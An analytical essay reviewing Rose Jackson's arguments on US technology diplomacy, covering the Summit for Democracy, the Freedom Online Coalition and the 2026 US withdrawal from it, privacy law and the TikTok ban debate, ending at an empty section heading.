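# Rose Jackson on US Tech Diplomacy and a Foreign Policy for Digital Technology

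## Who Rose Jackson is and what she argued in 2021

Rose Jackson is an American former diplomat who directed the Democracy + Tech Initiative at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. Her subject is technology diplomacy, in which governments negotiate the rules for the internet and for the companies that run most of it. From 2021 she argued that the United States should treat those rules as foreign policy, work on them with other democracies, and meet the same standards at home that it asks of other countries.

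Diplomats speak of a "free, open, secure, and interoperable" internet, or the open internet for short. They mean one global network that states do not censor or split into national pieces. Under multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, engineers and civil society run that network together; the rival model leaves the decisions to governments alone. The main UN meeting on the multistakeholder pattern is the Internet Governance Forum. When the Democracy + Tech Initiative announced an event about the forum in June 2025, in DFRLab's *Why the UN's Internet Governance Forum still matters twenty years on*, its staff described the open internet as increasingly at risk. (DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab, the Atlantic Council unit in which Jackson worked.)

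Digital authoritarianism is a state's use of digital technology to censor, watch and control people, and the spread of such practices to other countries. China and Russia are the usual examples. Democracy Digest's *Democracies pledge to curb autocrats' access to repressive tech* mentions software for tracking dissidents and journalists, shaping public opinion and censoring information.

Jackson came to technology policy from human rights work. According to the Atlantic Council's profile, *Rose Jackson*, she advised Senator Chris Coons on foreign policy and then, under President Obama, served as chief of staff of the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor. She recalled in Wheaton College's *Ambassador of change* that in that job she spent about half of each month travelling with the assistant secretary, Tom Malinowski, and worked with the families of political prisoners.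 She also said that her jobs in the field, in Congress, in the executive branch and at a foundation had shown her how the pieces fit together. She returned to this theme when she later complained to the Senate that its committees study the same platforms in isolation from one another. In between, she founded and ran Beacon, a company that used data and marketing technology to get people to take civic and political action, which presumably taught her something about the trade in personal data that she later criticised.

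The Atlantic Council now lists her as a former director. She was still director in June 2024, when she spoke at a UN forum on the internet and development; DFRLab's *Rose Jackson* lists the speech. The date she left and her present job are not public. Tess deBlanc-Knowles now oversees the initiative and the council's other technology programmes, according to the Atlantic Council's *Tess deBlanc-Knowles*.

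### The essay on the Summit for Democracy

In November 2021 Jackson and Daniel Fried, a former ambassador to Poland and assistant secretary of state for Europe, published *How to get Biden's democracy summit right* with the Atlantic Council. President Biden was about to open the first Summit for Democracy, an online meeting at which governments would pledge democratic reforms, and he had invited 108 countries. Fried and Jackson had talked to summit planners, foreign officials and civil-society leaders, and they thought the concept was sound. Most of the text is about invitations, corruption and follow-up. In a short section on technology, they called its effect on societies "existential to the trajectory of democracy" and found the summit's plans for it less substantial than those for other topics.

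Their argument starts from the idea that the internet is a shared system. People in most countries use one network and many of the same services, so one government's rule or one company's choice can change what people elsewhere see and do.

Authoritarian governments exploit this by pressuring companies. A growing number require firms to store data inside the country, employ local workers and accept criminal liability. These demands give a government leverage, because its police can reach the servers and arrest the employees. Fried and Jackson only list the demands, but Jackson gave two examples a few weeks later in the *Written Testimony of Rose Jackson* (2021), submitted to a Senate subcommittee. India had ordered platforms to appoint local staff who would answer takedown requests and personally face criminal charges if their companies refused. Russia had threatened Google's and Apple's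 employees there to make the companies remove an opposition party's app. A company that gives in to one government after another moves towards the lowest standard among them.

(India is an awkward case for an essay that pins these demands on authoritarian states, since Biden had invited it to the summit as a democracy.)

Fried and Jackson proposed that democracies agree on norms, with companies signing up to them and activists helping to shape them. They expected autocracies to dismiss the norms loudly, but argued that the norms would still give companies under pressure a reason to refuse. Even informal norms could become templates for formal global standards, which would isolate the autocracies and any of their technology firms trying to win customers worldwide.

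The step from norm to refusal looks like the weakest one. A norm restrains a company only if customers, investors or a government penalize it for ignoring the norm, and Fried and Jackson don't say who would. A statement of principle from friendly governments seems weak against a threat to employees in Moscow. However, they wrote only that norms "may" lead to refusal.

Fried and Jackson wanted the summit to work in parallel with the Trade and Technology Council, a joint US-EU forum that came out of Biden's trip to Europe in June 2021 and had just started on some of the same questions. The summit would bring in more countries and more people from industry and civil society. They also welcomed the State Department's plan for a cyberspace bureau. All of this rested on the assumption that Washington and Brussels wanted roughly the same rules, which has held up poorly. In August 2025 the Atlantic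 Council published an analysis of why the US-EU dispute over free speech would escalate, and in March 2026 it published a piece by Kenneth Propp on tensions over trade and technology.

Fried and Jackson also supported the administration's decision to invite governments on the basis of pledges, because it spared the United States from deciding which countries count as democracies. This meant inviting some awkward guests, such as Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines and Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil. To offset their presence, Fried and Jackson proposed giving the stage to democracy activists from those countries, and to Russian activists as well, though Putin was not invited. They wanted any grand declaration to wait for the second summit so that people outside government could help write it. For follow-up, they suggested using standing bodies, including the Trade and Technology Council, the G7 and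 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. They also wrote that every commitment had to connect domestic and foreign policy, which they admitted is hard for any bureaucracy and even harder politically.

Fried and Jackson drew on two precedents. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union agreed to human rights principles alongside Western governments. Sceptics disliked the Soviet Union's inclusion, but dissidents in the Soviet bloc used the text to hold their rulers to those principles. The second precedent, the Community of Democracies, served as a warning. Madeleine Albright, then US secretary of state, and the Polish foreign minister Bronisław Geremek launched it in 2000 with high-level American support and its own structures, but two decades later Fried and Jackson judged that it "punches below its weight".

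Helsinki is good evidence for inviting governments on the basis of pledges and for putting activists at the centre. It is much weaker evidence for the technology argument, because citizens made the Helsinki principles matter by confronting their own governments, and no company had to turn down a profitable market. The warning also counts against some of the authors' own advice. They proposed the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that coordinates on human rights online, as one of the standing bodies for follow-up, but a few paragraphs later they named it as another effort that had languished.

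### Why US law at home matters abroad

Jackson again linked domestic and foreign policy on December 9, 2021, when she testified before a Senate subcommittee on communications and media. The hearing was about harmful algorithms, and most of her submission dealt with targeted advertising and privacy. She also argued that "our lack of clear regulatory frameworks at home is a foreign policy weakness". DFRLab's *Democracy + Tech Initiative Director Rose Jackson Testifies to Senate* (2021) summarised this point as the United States ceding power to other countries, including China, by taking no position on data and privacy.

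Jackson argued that American companies operate worldwide and obey the rules they encounter, so where the United States writes none, they follow other governments' rules. Her main example was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Countries from Brazil to Kenya followed its standard in their own legislation, and most US companies already complied with it, though they generally didn't extend its protections to Americans. The United States, home to most of the big platforms, had no comprehensive national privacy law to offer as a model.

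She also worried about disagreement among allies. Britain and Canada were considering laws that would make companies search for and remove loosely defined "harmful" speech, and Australia had already passed one with a 24-hour deadline. Jackson argued that such divisions between democracies help China and other authoritarian states, which would prefer a "splinternet", a network broken into pieces that each state controls. She asked Congress for a federal privacy law. She wanted the administration to have a technology lead in the White House with authority across foreign, economic and domestic policy, and to give technology more weight in diplomacy.

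The European example is better evidence than anything in the November essay, since one jurisdiction's rules changed what companies and other legislatures did. But those rules were binding law backed by a very large market, unlike a norm adopted at a summit. The EU's law had also applied for three years when India and Russia pressured companies through their local staff, and a privacy statute could not have stopped a takedown order. So the testimony supports the claim that a country without laws of its own loses influence over the rules that others adopt, but Jackson said little about whether an American privacy law would help a company stand up to Moscow.

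### The case against the summit

A critic writing in the Foreign Policy article *Biden's Democracy Summit Could Backfire* was glad that the pandemic had moved the summit online, because the president and his staff would spend less time on "what is at best a secondary activity". The critic doubted that the meeting had a clear purpose and suspected that it would end in pious proclamations. The more damaging objection was that the United States was poorly placed to show that democracies govern better than autocracies, which is how they win people over. The Economist Intelligence Unit rated it a "flawed democracy", and one of its two major parties still refused to accept the result of the 2020 election.

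Fried and Jackson don't mention this critic, but their essay contains a reply. They partly agreed about the summit's purpose. They thought a declaration of principles on its own would look unconnected to real problems, so they pressed for specific commitments and for someone to monitor them. They conceded the point about the host almost entirely, naming partisan interference in vote counting and the long history of racial voter suppression, and they wanted the United States to stop declaring itself perfect and talk openly about its faults. But they noted that the executive branch can't fix these things without Congress and the states. The summit's credibility therefore depended on people who were not organising it. Their only answer to the objection about the president's time was that the moment was urgent.

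Brookings' *The Democracy Summit must be paired with a democracy strategy* took a position between the two. It supported the summit but called for a formal US democracy strategy, signed by the president and covering both home and abroad, and suggested that the National Security Council should arguably put the strategy first. Its reasoning about credibility is close to Fried and Jackson's. It argued that admitting weaknesses in American practice, and spending money to address them, would help efforts overseas.

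When the first summit ended, the South China Morning Post reported analysts' doubts about the summit's size, its unfocused message and the democratic credentials of some guests.

### What became of the technology pledges

Officials from 98 governments took part in the 2021 summit and announced about 750 commitments, according to Keutgen, Heinmaa and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Engagement After Two Summits for Democracy*, a review for the intergovernmental body International IDEA. New America's *Tech & Democracy* (2022) counted more than 100 written commitments on technology. The subject became more prominent at the second summit, in March 2023, when five countries each hosted an event on a theme and the American theme was "Advancing technology for democracy".

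Finding out what governments then did is harder. Keutgen and colleagues could obtain only 16 self-reports. They called the results mixed, with real progress in Moldova and Zambia and little or none in some other countries. A year later, as the third summit opened in Seoul, Brookings' *Advancing Summit for Democracy commitments* (2024) still called for more monitoring and reporting of results. Fried and Jackson had warned of roughly this failure.

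The United States then put just over $420 million into its Presidential Initiative for Democratic Renewal in 2021 and announced another $690 million in 2023, according to an official in the White House's *Background Press Call Previewing Day Two of the Summit for Democracy* (2023). Technology was one of the initiative's five areas, so the totals give little indication of how much went to it.

The record is clearest on surveillance tools. At the 2021 Summit for Democracy, the United States and a few partners launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative to keep these tools from governments that would use them for repression. By March 2023 the initiative had 24 subscribing states, which had agreed on a code of conduct for updating their export rules. Thompson Hine SmarTrade's *Summit for Democracy Subscribing States Issue Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023) lists them. SIPRI (2024),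 the Stockholm peace research institute, called the code a key achievement of the second summit. But the code is voluntary, and the list does not include Israel, the home of NSO Group, probably the best-known spyware maker.

A set of principles on governments' own use of surveillance technology, released at the same time, also has no legal force (Nextgov, *Guiding Principles on Spyware Emphasize Human Rights, Accountability*, 2023). In a joint statement published by the UK government, a smaller group of countries promised safeguards on their own use of commercial spyware and controls on exports to likely abusers. CNAS (2023), a Washington security think tank, called the summit's discussions a good first step and said that democracies now had to make the guardrails effective, partly by influencing the companies' investors.

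The measures with legal force were American. In March 2023 Biden signed an order barring US agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens national security and that foreign actors have used to violate human rights, and in July the Commerce Department put export controls on four spyware entities, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The department had begun such listings in November 2021, with NSO Group among the first, so the idea didn't come from the summit. These steps fit Jackson's view that influence abroad starts with rules at home. But they deal with governments as buyers of spyware and with the firms that sell it. Neither these steps nor the voluntary texts give Google or Apple a reason to refuse when a government threatens their local staff, which was the problem Jackson set out to solve in the technology section of her 2021 essay.

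## The Declaration for the Future of the Internet and the Freedom Online Coalition, from 2022

On April 28, 2022, the United States and 60 partners launched the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, another set of norms for friendly governments to adopt. Signatories promised not to shut down the internet at home, block lawful content or use the internet to undermine elections. They also promised not to use unlawful surveillance or tools such as social scoring, and to protect the multistakeholder system that runs the internet's technical core (Council of the European Union, *Declaration for the Future of the Internet*, 2022).

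The Declaration for the Future of the Internet states that its principles are "not legally binding" and that policymakers should treat them as a reference. Each signatory kept its "regulatory autonomy", and the signatories created no body to check compliance. The White House called the Declaration a political commitment. India, whose orders to platforms Jackson had described to the Senate, did not sign at the launch. Israel did, but a year later it was not among the states that backed the export code for surveillance tools.

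The digital rights group Access Now objected to the Declaration in *Empty Promises?*, published on the day of the launch. It liked the call for a single global internet but complained that the Declaration "largely avoids" mass surveillance, which the US government and its Five Eyes intelligence partners had pioneered. It also found little in the text to restrain the big platforms' collection of personal data.

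The complaint is mostly right, though the Declaration does include some language on surveillance. Signatories renounced "unlawful" surveillance and agreed that a state's access to personal data needs a basis in law and must respect human rights. A government whose legislature has authorised bulk collection can say that it already complies.

Peter Micek, Access Now's general counsel, said that the Declaration came "out of a black box" and that, as far as he could see, nobody had consulted civil society on it. The White House said it had worked with civil society, industry and academia over the previous year. Both accounts could be true if officials discussed the general vision widely and then drafted the text in private. Micek also thought the Declaration was largely redundant, because groups like the Freedom Online Coalition (FOC) had already debated and published much of the same material.

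Jackson wrote at length about the coalition but seems not to have commented publicly on the Declaration.

### How the coalition works

In December 2022 Jackson and two colleagues, Fiddler and Malaret, published DFRLab's primer *An introduction to the Freedom Online Coalition*. Jackson was once chief of staff at the State Department bureau that handled the coalition for the United States. The primer draws on the coalition's published minutes, declarations and other documents. DFRLab staff also interviewed civil-society leaders who had worked with the coalition, consulted former officials from member governments, and asked the coalition's support staff about its money and structure.

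Interviews were probably the only way to learn much about a body that does a lot of its work in private. But the authors rarely attribute opinions to particular people. They describe most debates as being between "some" and "others", so a reader can't tell how many people are on each side.

The coalition began in The Hague in December 2011, after the Arab Spring, when activists had organised protests online and governments had responded with censorship and surveillance. Its members coordinate their diplomacy on the principle that people should have the same rights online as offline. (Even basic counts are slippery. The primer gives the membership as both 34 and 35. Three countries joined in 2023 and brought the total to 38, so 35 was probably right by the end of 2022.)

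The coalition is not a legal entity. Members elect a different country to chair it each year, and the chair sets the agenda with help from a smaller group of governments. A Support Unit at Global Partners Digital, a London organisation, handles the daily work. It had an executive director, three dedicated staff and a budget of just over $625,000 in 2022. Eight governments contributed voluntarily to the 2022–2023 budget, and the amount changes from year to year.

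A government that wants to join the coalition must show a commitment to human rights and internet freedom at home and in its foreign policy. The coalition can also expel a member. The chair or one of the supporting governments recommends expulsion, and the full coalition receives a written case. The member is expelled if no one objects, which seems to give every member a veto. No one had ever used the procedure.

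### The record up to 2022

The coalition's most visible products are its conferences and joint statements. Jackson, Fiddler and Malaret counted only one joint statement against a named country, a 2013 condemnation of Vietnam's internet legislation. That statement set off a long argument among members, some of whom worried about damaging their relations with the countries concerned. In 2022 Canada, as chair, introduced a procedure that lets members opt in to a statement about a particular government. In March 2022 Canada also used a separate device, the chair's statement, to condemn Russian disinformation about the invasion of Ukraine, and nineteen members signed it.

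The count of one was already out of date when the primer came out. Two months earlier, the United States had drafted a statement against Iran's internet shutdowns, and all 34 members endorsed it, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Joint Statement on Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2022). So the coalition could act together against a named government when the case was flagrant enough and a large member drafted the statement.

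The Support Unit keeps a list of the officials responsible for internet freedom in each government, which matters because diplomats change posts often. The coalition also launched a fund for people defending digital rights under repressive governments, with a budget of 3.5 million euros through 2023. That is several times the Support Unit's 2022 budget, although the two budgets cover different periods.

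### Snowden and the problem of looking within

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing classified documents, leaked by the US National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden, that revealed the extent of American digital surveillance. The coalition had been criticising other governments for violating rights online, and now one of its founders was accused of doing the same. Jackson, Fiddler and Malaret called this "an unavoidable earthquake and credibility challenge".

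Members responded at their 2014 conference in Tallinn by acknowledging the concern about surveillance and calling on governments to set up strong domestic oversight. Officials and outside experts seriously discussed surveillance and civil liberties in a working group, but members paid little attention to its recommendations, and some of the civil-society participants gave up on the coalition. Governments became less enthusiastic too, and in 2015 they began a strategic review. The review found that members still supported the coalition but wanted a clearer mandate and goals.

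Jason Pielemeier handled the coalition at the State Department from about 2014 to 2017. On a December 2022 panel, recorded in the Atlantic Council's *Can the Freedom Online Coalition live up to its potential?*, he said the scandal had also been useful because it gave his office a reason to approach parts of the government that it rarely dealt with. Senior officials from the Justice Department and the office of the Director of National Intelligence answered a working group's questions by video. The Dutch and British governments brought in their own security ministries for similar sessions before other priorities took over.

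This is decent evidence for Jackson's link between domestic and foreign policy, because a promise made abroad gave diplomats some leverage with agencies at home. Pielemeier did not claim that the promise changed what those agencies did, though, and the effect faded once the pressure eased.

### What the coalition is for

Jackson, Fiddler and Malaret wrote that people regularly bring up the coalition as "a conceptually important body with disappointing impact". They traced much of the disappointment to disagreement about its mission. The narrowest view is that members should coordinate statements about individual countries, and the broadest is that they should win more governments over to the open internet. Someone who wants sharp public statements will probably prefer a small group of committed members, while someone who wants to win over more governments will prefer a large one.

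The same disagreement makes impact hard to judge. Quiet diplomacy may succeed without leaving any public trace, so people who want forceful rebukes will think it failed.

Jackson and her co-authors suggested that one way the coalition could prove its worth was to bring resources and attention to cases like Russia's pressure on Apple and Google in 2021, a subject of her Senate testimony. This is the closest that Jackson's published work from these years comes to saying who would support a company that refuses such demands. But they gave no example of the coalition doing this, and they did not explain what it could offer a firm whose employees face arrest.

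At the Atlantic Council panel, Katherine Maher, a former chief executive of the Wikimedia Foundation, argued that a company bargaining alone with its host government is in a weak position, so it has a selfish reason to support international bodies that can back it up. The moderator, Jochai Ben-Avie, agreed but said that he had helped cut back Mozilla's involvement with the coalition when he worked there, and that companies need to see results before they spend time on it.

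Shortages of money and staff limit what any of these versions could achieve. The coalition has no dedicated source of funds, so it struggles to plan more than a year ahead, and US budget cuts during Trump's first term disrupted its work. Members created a group in 2017 to make funding more predictable, but it never became operational. Some people also saw a conflict of interest at Global Partners Digital because it ran the coalition's office while also advocating on digital rights.

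The primer also raised the question of what a government gains by joining the coalition and whether it loses anything by staying out. According to the primer, people familiar with the coalition's operations saw this question as important and underexamined. It probably matters more than the argument about staffing, because a government that gains little from membership has little reason to fund the coalition or to change its own behaviour to stay in it.

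### A small tent or a large one

The coalition has always been wary of looking like a Western club that lectures everyone else, and in 2022 it was still largely Western. At the Atlantic Council panel, Tatiana Tropina, a cybersecurity scholar at Leiden University and a member of the coalition's Advisory Network of outside experts, opposed the obvious remedy of admitting more countries. She said that the coalition was already not small, with 34 countries, and that it had no way to make members keep their promises. She had seen two departments of the same government deliver contradictory messages at different meetings, and had met officials who had never heard of the coalition their country belonged to. She warned that a coalition of sixty members might not issue any statements.

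Maher saw more of a dilemma, because keeping out a government with a mixed record can also isolate activists in that country, who gain access to the coalition through their government's membership. But she sided with Tropina for the time being, and preferred to work with additional countries on particular issues until the coalition had settled its purpose and resources. Pielemeier reported that advisers from underrepresented regions wanted their governments involved, and suggested looser arrangements, such as the observer status that no country had yet used.

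So the panelists disagreed less than the question implied, and none of them argued for rapid expansion. The panel also isn't independent support for the primer, because the primer thanks Maher, Pielemeier and Ben-Avie for their help. Tropina's point about enforcement still seems right to me, because adding members won't help if the existing ones can't hold one another to account.

### The United States as chair

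The United States chaired the Freedom Online Coalition in 2023. On March 27, Jackson introduced a public event held during the coalition's first strategy meeting of the year. DFRLab published the transcript in *Wendy Sherman on the United States’ priorities*. Jackson said that "antidemocratic laws have a tendency of getting copied" and that when democracies take different approaches to the internet, authoritarians find it easier to justify laws that silence and surveil people. She argued that democracies therefore had to align their approaches at home and abroad.

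Jackson gave no examples in this short introduction, but the spread of the European privacy law shows that legislatures copy one another. The point about excuses is harder to assess. Russia would presumably have pressured Apple and Google regardless of Australian or British law. A democratic precedent probably matters more to governments that still want to look respectable.

Earlier that day Biden had issued the spyware order, which Sherman, then deputy secretary of state, described as the first to restrict the US government's own use of such tools. Jackson thought it showed "the stakes and potential of this work". The US government was restricting itself while asking others to do the same. But the order covered only commercial products, not the agencies' own surveillance programmes, which had damaged the coalition's credibility in 2013.

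Sherman set out four goals for the year:

- protecting fundamental freedoms, including by countering internet shutdowns
- building resilience against digital authoritarianism and the misuse of technology, spyware included
- agreeing on policies to stop governments using AI for censorship and repression
- widening digital inclusion

The coalition had 36 members at that point, according to DFRLab's *What to expect from the world's democratic tech alliance* (2023). It ended the year with 38, plus Taiwan as its first observer. The Freedom Online Coalition's *End of Year Report 2023* (2024) includes the US team's account of the chairmanship. The United States led work on the voluntary principles for governments' use of surveillance technology, which 11 countries outside the coalition also endorsed. Members issued a statement against shutdowns during elections and principles for aid donors. Under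 these principles, donors should fund digital projects only where they can protect people against misuse of the technology.

The United States also worked on some of the coalition's organisational problems. Members revised its rules, partly to strengthen accountability, and revived the dormant funding group. These repairs look modest, since the group's stated job was to connect foreign policy with development aid rather than to give the Support Unit a steady income. One of the group's two chairs was USAID, the American aid agency that the Trump administration closed in 2025.

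In 2023, when the United States chaired the coalition, it still produced mostly documents, and nothing it produced was binding. However, membership kept growing after that year, reaching 42 by December 2024, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Freedom Online Coalition issues joint statement* (2024).

### The US withdrawal

On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the coalition. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), covers 66 organisations and gives only one reason, that belonging to or supporting them is "contrary to the interests of the United States". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) expands this to national interests, security, economic prosperity or sovereignty.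 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the groups "actively seek to constrain American sovereignty", according to TechRadar's *US withdraws from internet freedom bodies it deems "wasteful, ineffective and harmful"*.

These reasons apply to the whole list, not specifically to the coalition. The sovereignty argument fits the coalition badly, because it has no legal existence and can't bind its members. The formal notice came in a letter to Switzerland, the 2026 chair, on February 10. The Freedom Online Coalition (2026) responded with regret and said it remained open to working with the United States again.

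Konstantinos Komaitis, a colleague of Jackson's at the Atlantic Council, expected the coalition to survive but lose influence. In *Trump Ends America’s Leadership on Internet Freedom*, Komaitis (2026) argued that its statements had more effect because some of the governments backing them were also powerful in trade and security. He credited the 2022 statement on Iran with helping protesters get satellite links and tools for evading the blackout. That would be the best example of impact anyone has offered, but he named no company or activist who could confirm it.

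The first half of his prediction has held so far, since no other government appears to have followed the United States out. The coalition still had 41 members in July 2026, when it issued a joint statement on AI governance at the UN, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). It was also used to working without strong leadership, having had no chair in 2017 or for most of 2020 and having rewritten its rules during one of those gaps.

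There is also some evidence that the Freedom Online Coalition has lost reach. When Iran shut down the internet again in January 2026, Switzerland drafted a new statement. The coalition's *Joint Statement on Internet Shutdowns in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) lists 26 members and Taiwan as signatories, whereas all 34 members had endorsed the 2022 text. Twenty of the 26 are European and none is African. Ghana, Kenya, Mexico and Tunisia, all early members, are among those that did not sign.

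I wouldn't attribute all of this to the withdrawal. Norway and Spain are also missing, members could still add their names later, and governments may have had other reasons not to sign. But the result is consistent with American diplomats having done much of the persuading in 2022, and it makes the coalition look more like the Western club its members have tried not to become.

Jackson and her co-authors listed funding among the coalition's weaknesses in 2022, and it is the one you would expect the American withdrawal to expose first. The United States was one of eight contributors to the Support Unit, which grew out of an enlarged American grant. How much money the coalition lost is not public. The Freedom Online Coalition's minutes, *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #2 2026* (2026), describe some extra training as "subject to funding", but that might have been true in any year.

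The coalition's clearer weakness is in its incentives. The United States could leave by sending a letter, and it faced no visible penalty. The expulsion procedure didn't help, because expulsion only matters to a government that wants to stay. At the February meeting, members planned to use the coalition's 15th anniversary in December to clarify its "value proposition", and stressed that they had to show prospective members tangible benefits.

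## Competition with China and the case of TikTok, from 2024

In 2023, while American diplomats chaired the Freedom Online Coalition, Congress was considering bills to ban TikTok. About 150 million Americans used the short-video app, whose owner, ByteDance, is based in Beijing. Jackson thought a ban would do little for security and would do some harm to diplomacy. She argued this with Seth Stodder and Kenton Thibaut in *TikTok: Hate the Game, Not the Player*, a DFRLab report published in February 2024.

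The authors asked whether each danger officials had raised was unique to TikTok, and whether China could get the same result without the app. If it could, a ban would leave most of the danger in place, and industry-wide rules would be the better remedy.

The paper draws on research, interviews, and roundtables that DFRLab and another Atlantic Council centre held with specialists in China, investment security, law and disinformation. Its technical evidence comes from other groups' tests of TikTok. It relies on public evidence, whereas members of Congress had classified briefings.

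### What Beijing can order a company to do

The paper identified one risk that sets TikTok apart. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work (Article 7) and lets the agencies demand that help (Article 14), both at home and abroad (Article 10). An agency could therefore order ByteDance to hand over Americans' data or change what the app shows them, and executives who refused could be detained or prosecuted (Article 28). Jackson had described the same pressure on local staff to the Senate in 2021, but in ByteDance's case it would fall on the people who run the company.

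Jackson, Stodder and Thibaut found no public evidence that China had used TikTok this way systematically, but they found worrying individual reports. A former ByteDance executive alleged that Communist Party officials used a "superuser" credential to find protesters in Hong Kong in 2018. *Forbes* reported in 2022 that ByteDance employees had accessed journalists' IP addresses to look for their sources. TikTok's chief executive told Congress that the company had never given US user data to the Chinese government.

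### The same data from other sellers

Through ByteDance, a Chinese intelligence officer might get the location of an American soldier who uses TikTok, along with the soldier's phone details, viewing habits and activity on websites opened in the app. TikTok's in-app browser contains code that can record keystrokes, including passwords. Meta's apps have similar code, and both companies denied using it to record keystrokes. Citizen Lab, a research group, judged TikTok's data collection to be within industry norms and found no sign that the app bypassed users' permissions.

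The officer could also buy data from brokers, companies that buy personal records from apps, shops, card companies and public registers, combine them and sell the result. One broker, Acxiom, advertises 11,000 data points per consumer. Justin Sherman's team at Duke University bought data on active-duty service members, including their health, finances and religion, from US brokers that did little or no vetting. Sherman wrote in the Atlantic Council's *What Biden’s new executive order about Americans’ sensitive data really does* that some of it cost only twelve cents a person.

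Chinese hackers have also stolen millions of records from the US government's personnel office, the insurer Anthem, the credit bureau Equifax and the Marriott hotel chain.

A ban would stop China from getting Americans' data through TikTok and remove the chance of it slipping spyware into an app update, but China could still buy data from brokers or steal it. Jackson, Stodder and Thibaut concluded that TikTok's data "pales in comparison" with what China could already get in those ways.

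That argument is convincing for bulk data on the general public, but less so for dissidents or reporters, for whom current data from their phones may matter more than a large file from last year. The authors conceded that device access could be more serious for people the Chinese security services target. But brokers also sell location data, so even here the difference is one of degree.

### Influence campaigns and missing information

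Xi Jinping has called for China to gain "discourse power", the ability to shape public opinion at home and abroad, and Chinese campaigns pursue it across many platforms at once. Jackson and her coauthors wrote that Facebook and X had hosted far more influence operations than TikTok, including ones linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In August 2023 Meta removed a network of Chinese accounts that it described as the largest covert campaign it knew of. TikTok also had a record of suppressing videos about Tiananmen Square, Hong Kong and the Uyghurs. But they argued that a campaign using only TikTok would probably not work very well, and that China would continue its campaigns on other platforms after a ban.

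Later evidence partly supports them. Emerson Brooking of DFRLab wrote in an Atlantic Council collection in January 2025 that only one fake TikTok account close to the Chinese Communist Party seemed to have tried to influence the 2024 US election. Russia, which has no special control over TikTok, had used more than 12,800 accounts there in a campaign against Ukraine.

Whoever controls the recommendation system can also bury a subject without posting anything, a more worrying possibility that counting fake accounts would miss. For *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users’ beliefs* (2025), Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues opened new accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube and searched for topics sensitive to Beijing. TikTok showed them far less material critical of China than the other two did, even though users engaged more with critical videos than with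 favourable ones. In a survey of 1,214 Americans, heavy TikTok users also viewed China's human rights record more favourably. The survey can't show that the app changed anyone's mind, and none of this proves that a Chinese official gave an order. But it is better evidence of a skewed feed than anything available when Jackson and her co-authors wrote.

They argued convincingly that such questions stay open because American law required platforms to disclose almost nothing about their algorithms, moderation or data use, and because TikTok gave researchers no access to its data until 2023. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what China was doing on either TikTok or American platforms.

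### Whether a ban sets a precedent

Jackson, Stodder and Thibaut also objected on foreign policy grounds. China and Russia justify blocking Facebook and Twitter as protection against American espionage and influence. If Washington banned a major platform for similar reasons, both governments would cite the ban in bad faith to defend their own. China also wants the United States and Europe to abandon the open internet, and an American ban could help it persuade them.

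The authors worried most about a ban without a clear public reason. In early 2024, the most likely route to a ban was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses largely in secret. CFIUS had cleared the Chinese company Tencent's purchase of the game maker Sumo and let Tencent keep its holdings in Riot Games and Epic Games. Outsiders could not tell what rule distinguished ByteDance from Tencent.

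Jackson returned to the point in April 2024, days after Biden signed the law that forced a sale of TikTok. In an interview, *What's Next for TikTok, and US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2024), she asked how Washington would respond the next time Russia or India pressured an American platform. She also brought up the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which she seems not to have discussed in public elsewhere. She thought it incoherent to rally governments behind the declaration and then ban a platform arbitrarily.

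Anupam Chander, a Georgetown law professor on the same programme, feared a different precedent, that other governments would copy the United States and force the owners of foreign platforms to transfer them to someone local. Until then, governments that disliked a foreign platform usually had to tolerate it or ban it. American companies are foreign in every other country, so they have the most to lose if other governments do the same.

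Some of this has come true. Chinese state media accused Washington of "double standards", according to Shelly Hahn in the Atlantic Council collection. After the Supreme Court upheld the law, Goldman (2025), in *Supreme Court Upholds TikTok Ban, and Domestic and Foreign Censors Rejoice*, expected foreign censors to welcome the ruling. Evidence that a government has blocked or seized an app because of the American example is harder to find. China was blocking Facebook long before the American law, and India, a democracy, banned TikTok in 2020. The harm probably falls mostly on American diplomats, who now have a weaker answer when another government cites national security.

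### Privacy law or a forced sale

Jackson and her co-authors renewed her 2021 call for a federal privacy law and for joining domestic and foreign policy. They also wanted transparency rules for every company and a definition of "critical information infrastructure", meaning the communication systems the country can't do without. They noted that power grids are also privately run, but under strict rules.

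Some of Jackson's colleagues thought this missed what was special about TikTok. In the Atlantic Council's *Will the US crack down on TikTok?* (2024), Meg Reiss wrote that the main issue was whether the Chinese Communist Party could direct TikTok's parent company. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, explaining how the US government would defend the bill, pointed to TikTok's history of skirting rules on children's data and phone identifiers. She added that Chinese law is so opaque that Americans might never learn of a demand for their data.

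Their argument is strong because a privacy law works by threatening penalties. An executive in Beijing who receives a secret order from the Chinese government has to weigh an American fine against detention at home, and will presumably obey the order. A privacy law would also do little to control which videos an algorithm promotes. China can buy or steal similar data elsewhere, but that is a reason to close those routes as well.

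The best reply is that a law limiting what all apps collect would leave Beijing less data to demand. But this works only if TikTok obeys the law, and Jackson and her coauthors doubted that anyone could check. They examined Project Texas, TikTok's plan to keep American data on servers run by the US company Oracle and have outside inspectors read its code. They thought an inspector facing millions of lines would probably miss a well-hidden back door. Transparency rules have the same problem, at least as a remedy for deliberate deception.

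The critics therefore have the stronger argument about TikTok itself. Jackson came close to conceding this in March 2024, when she suggested that Congress could instead bar companies owned by states with a record of hostile acts against American digital infrastructure. She said this would include TikTok "and many other companies". Since ByteDance is formally a private company, such a rule would have to cover control as well as ownership. So she objected less to removing TikTok from Chinese control than to writing a law around one company.

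### The law, the ruling and the sale

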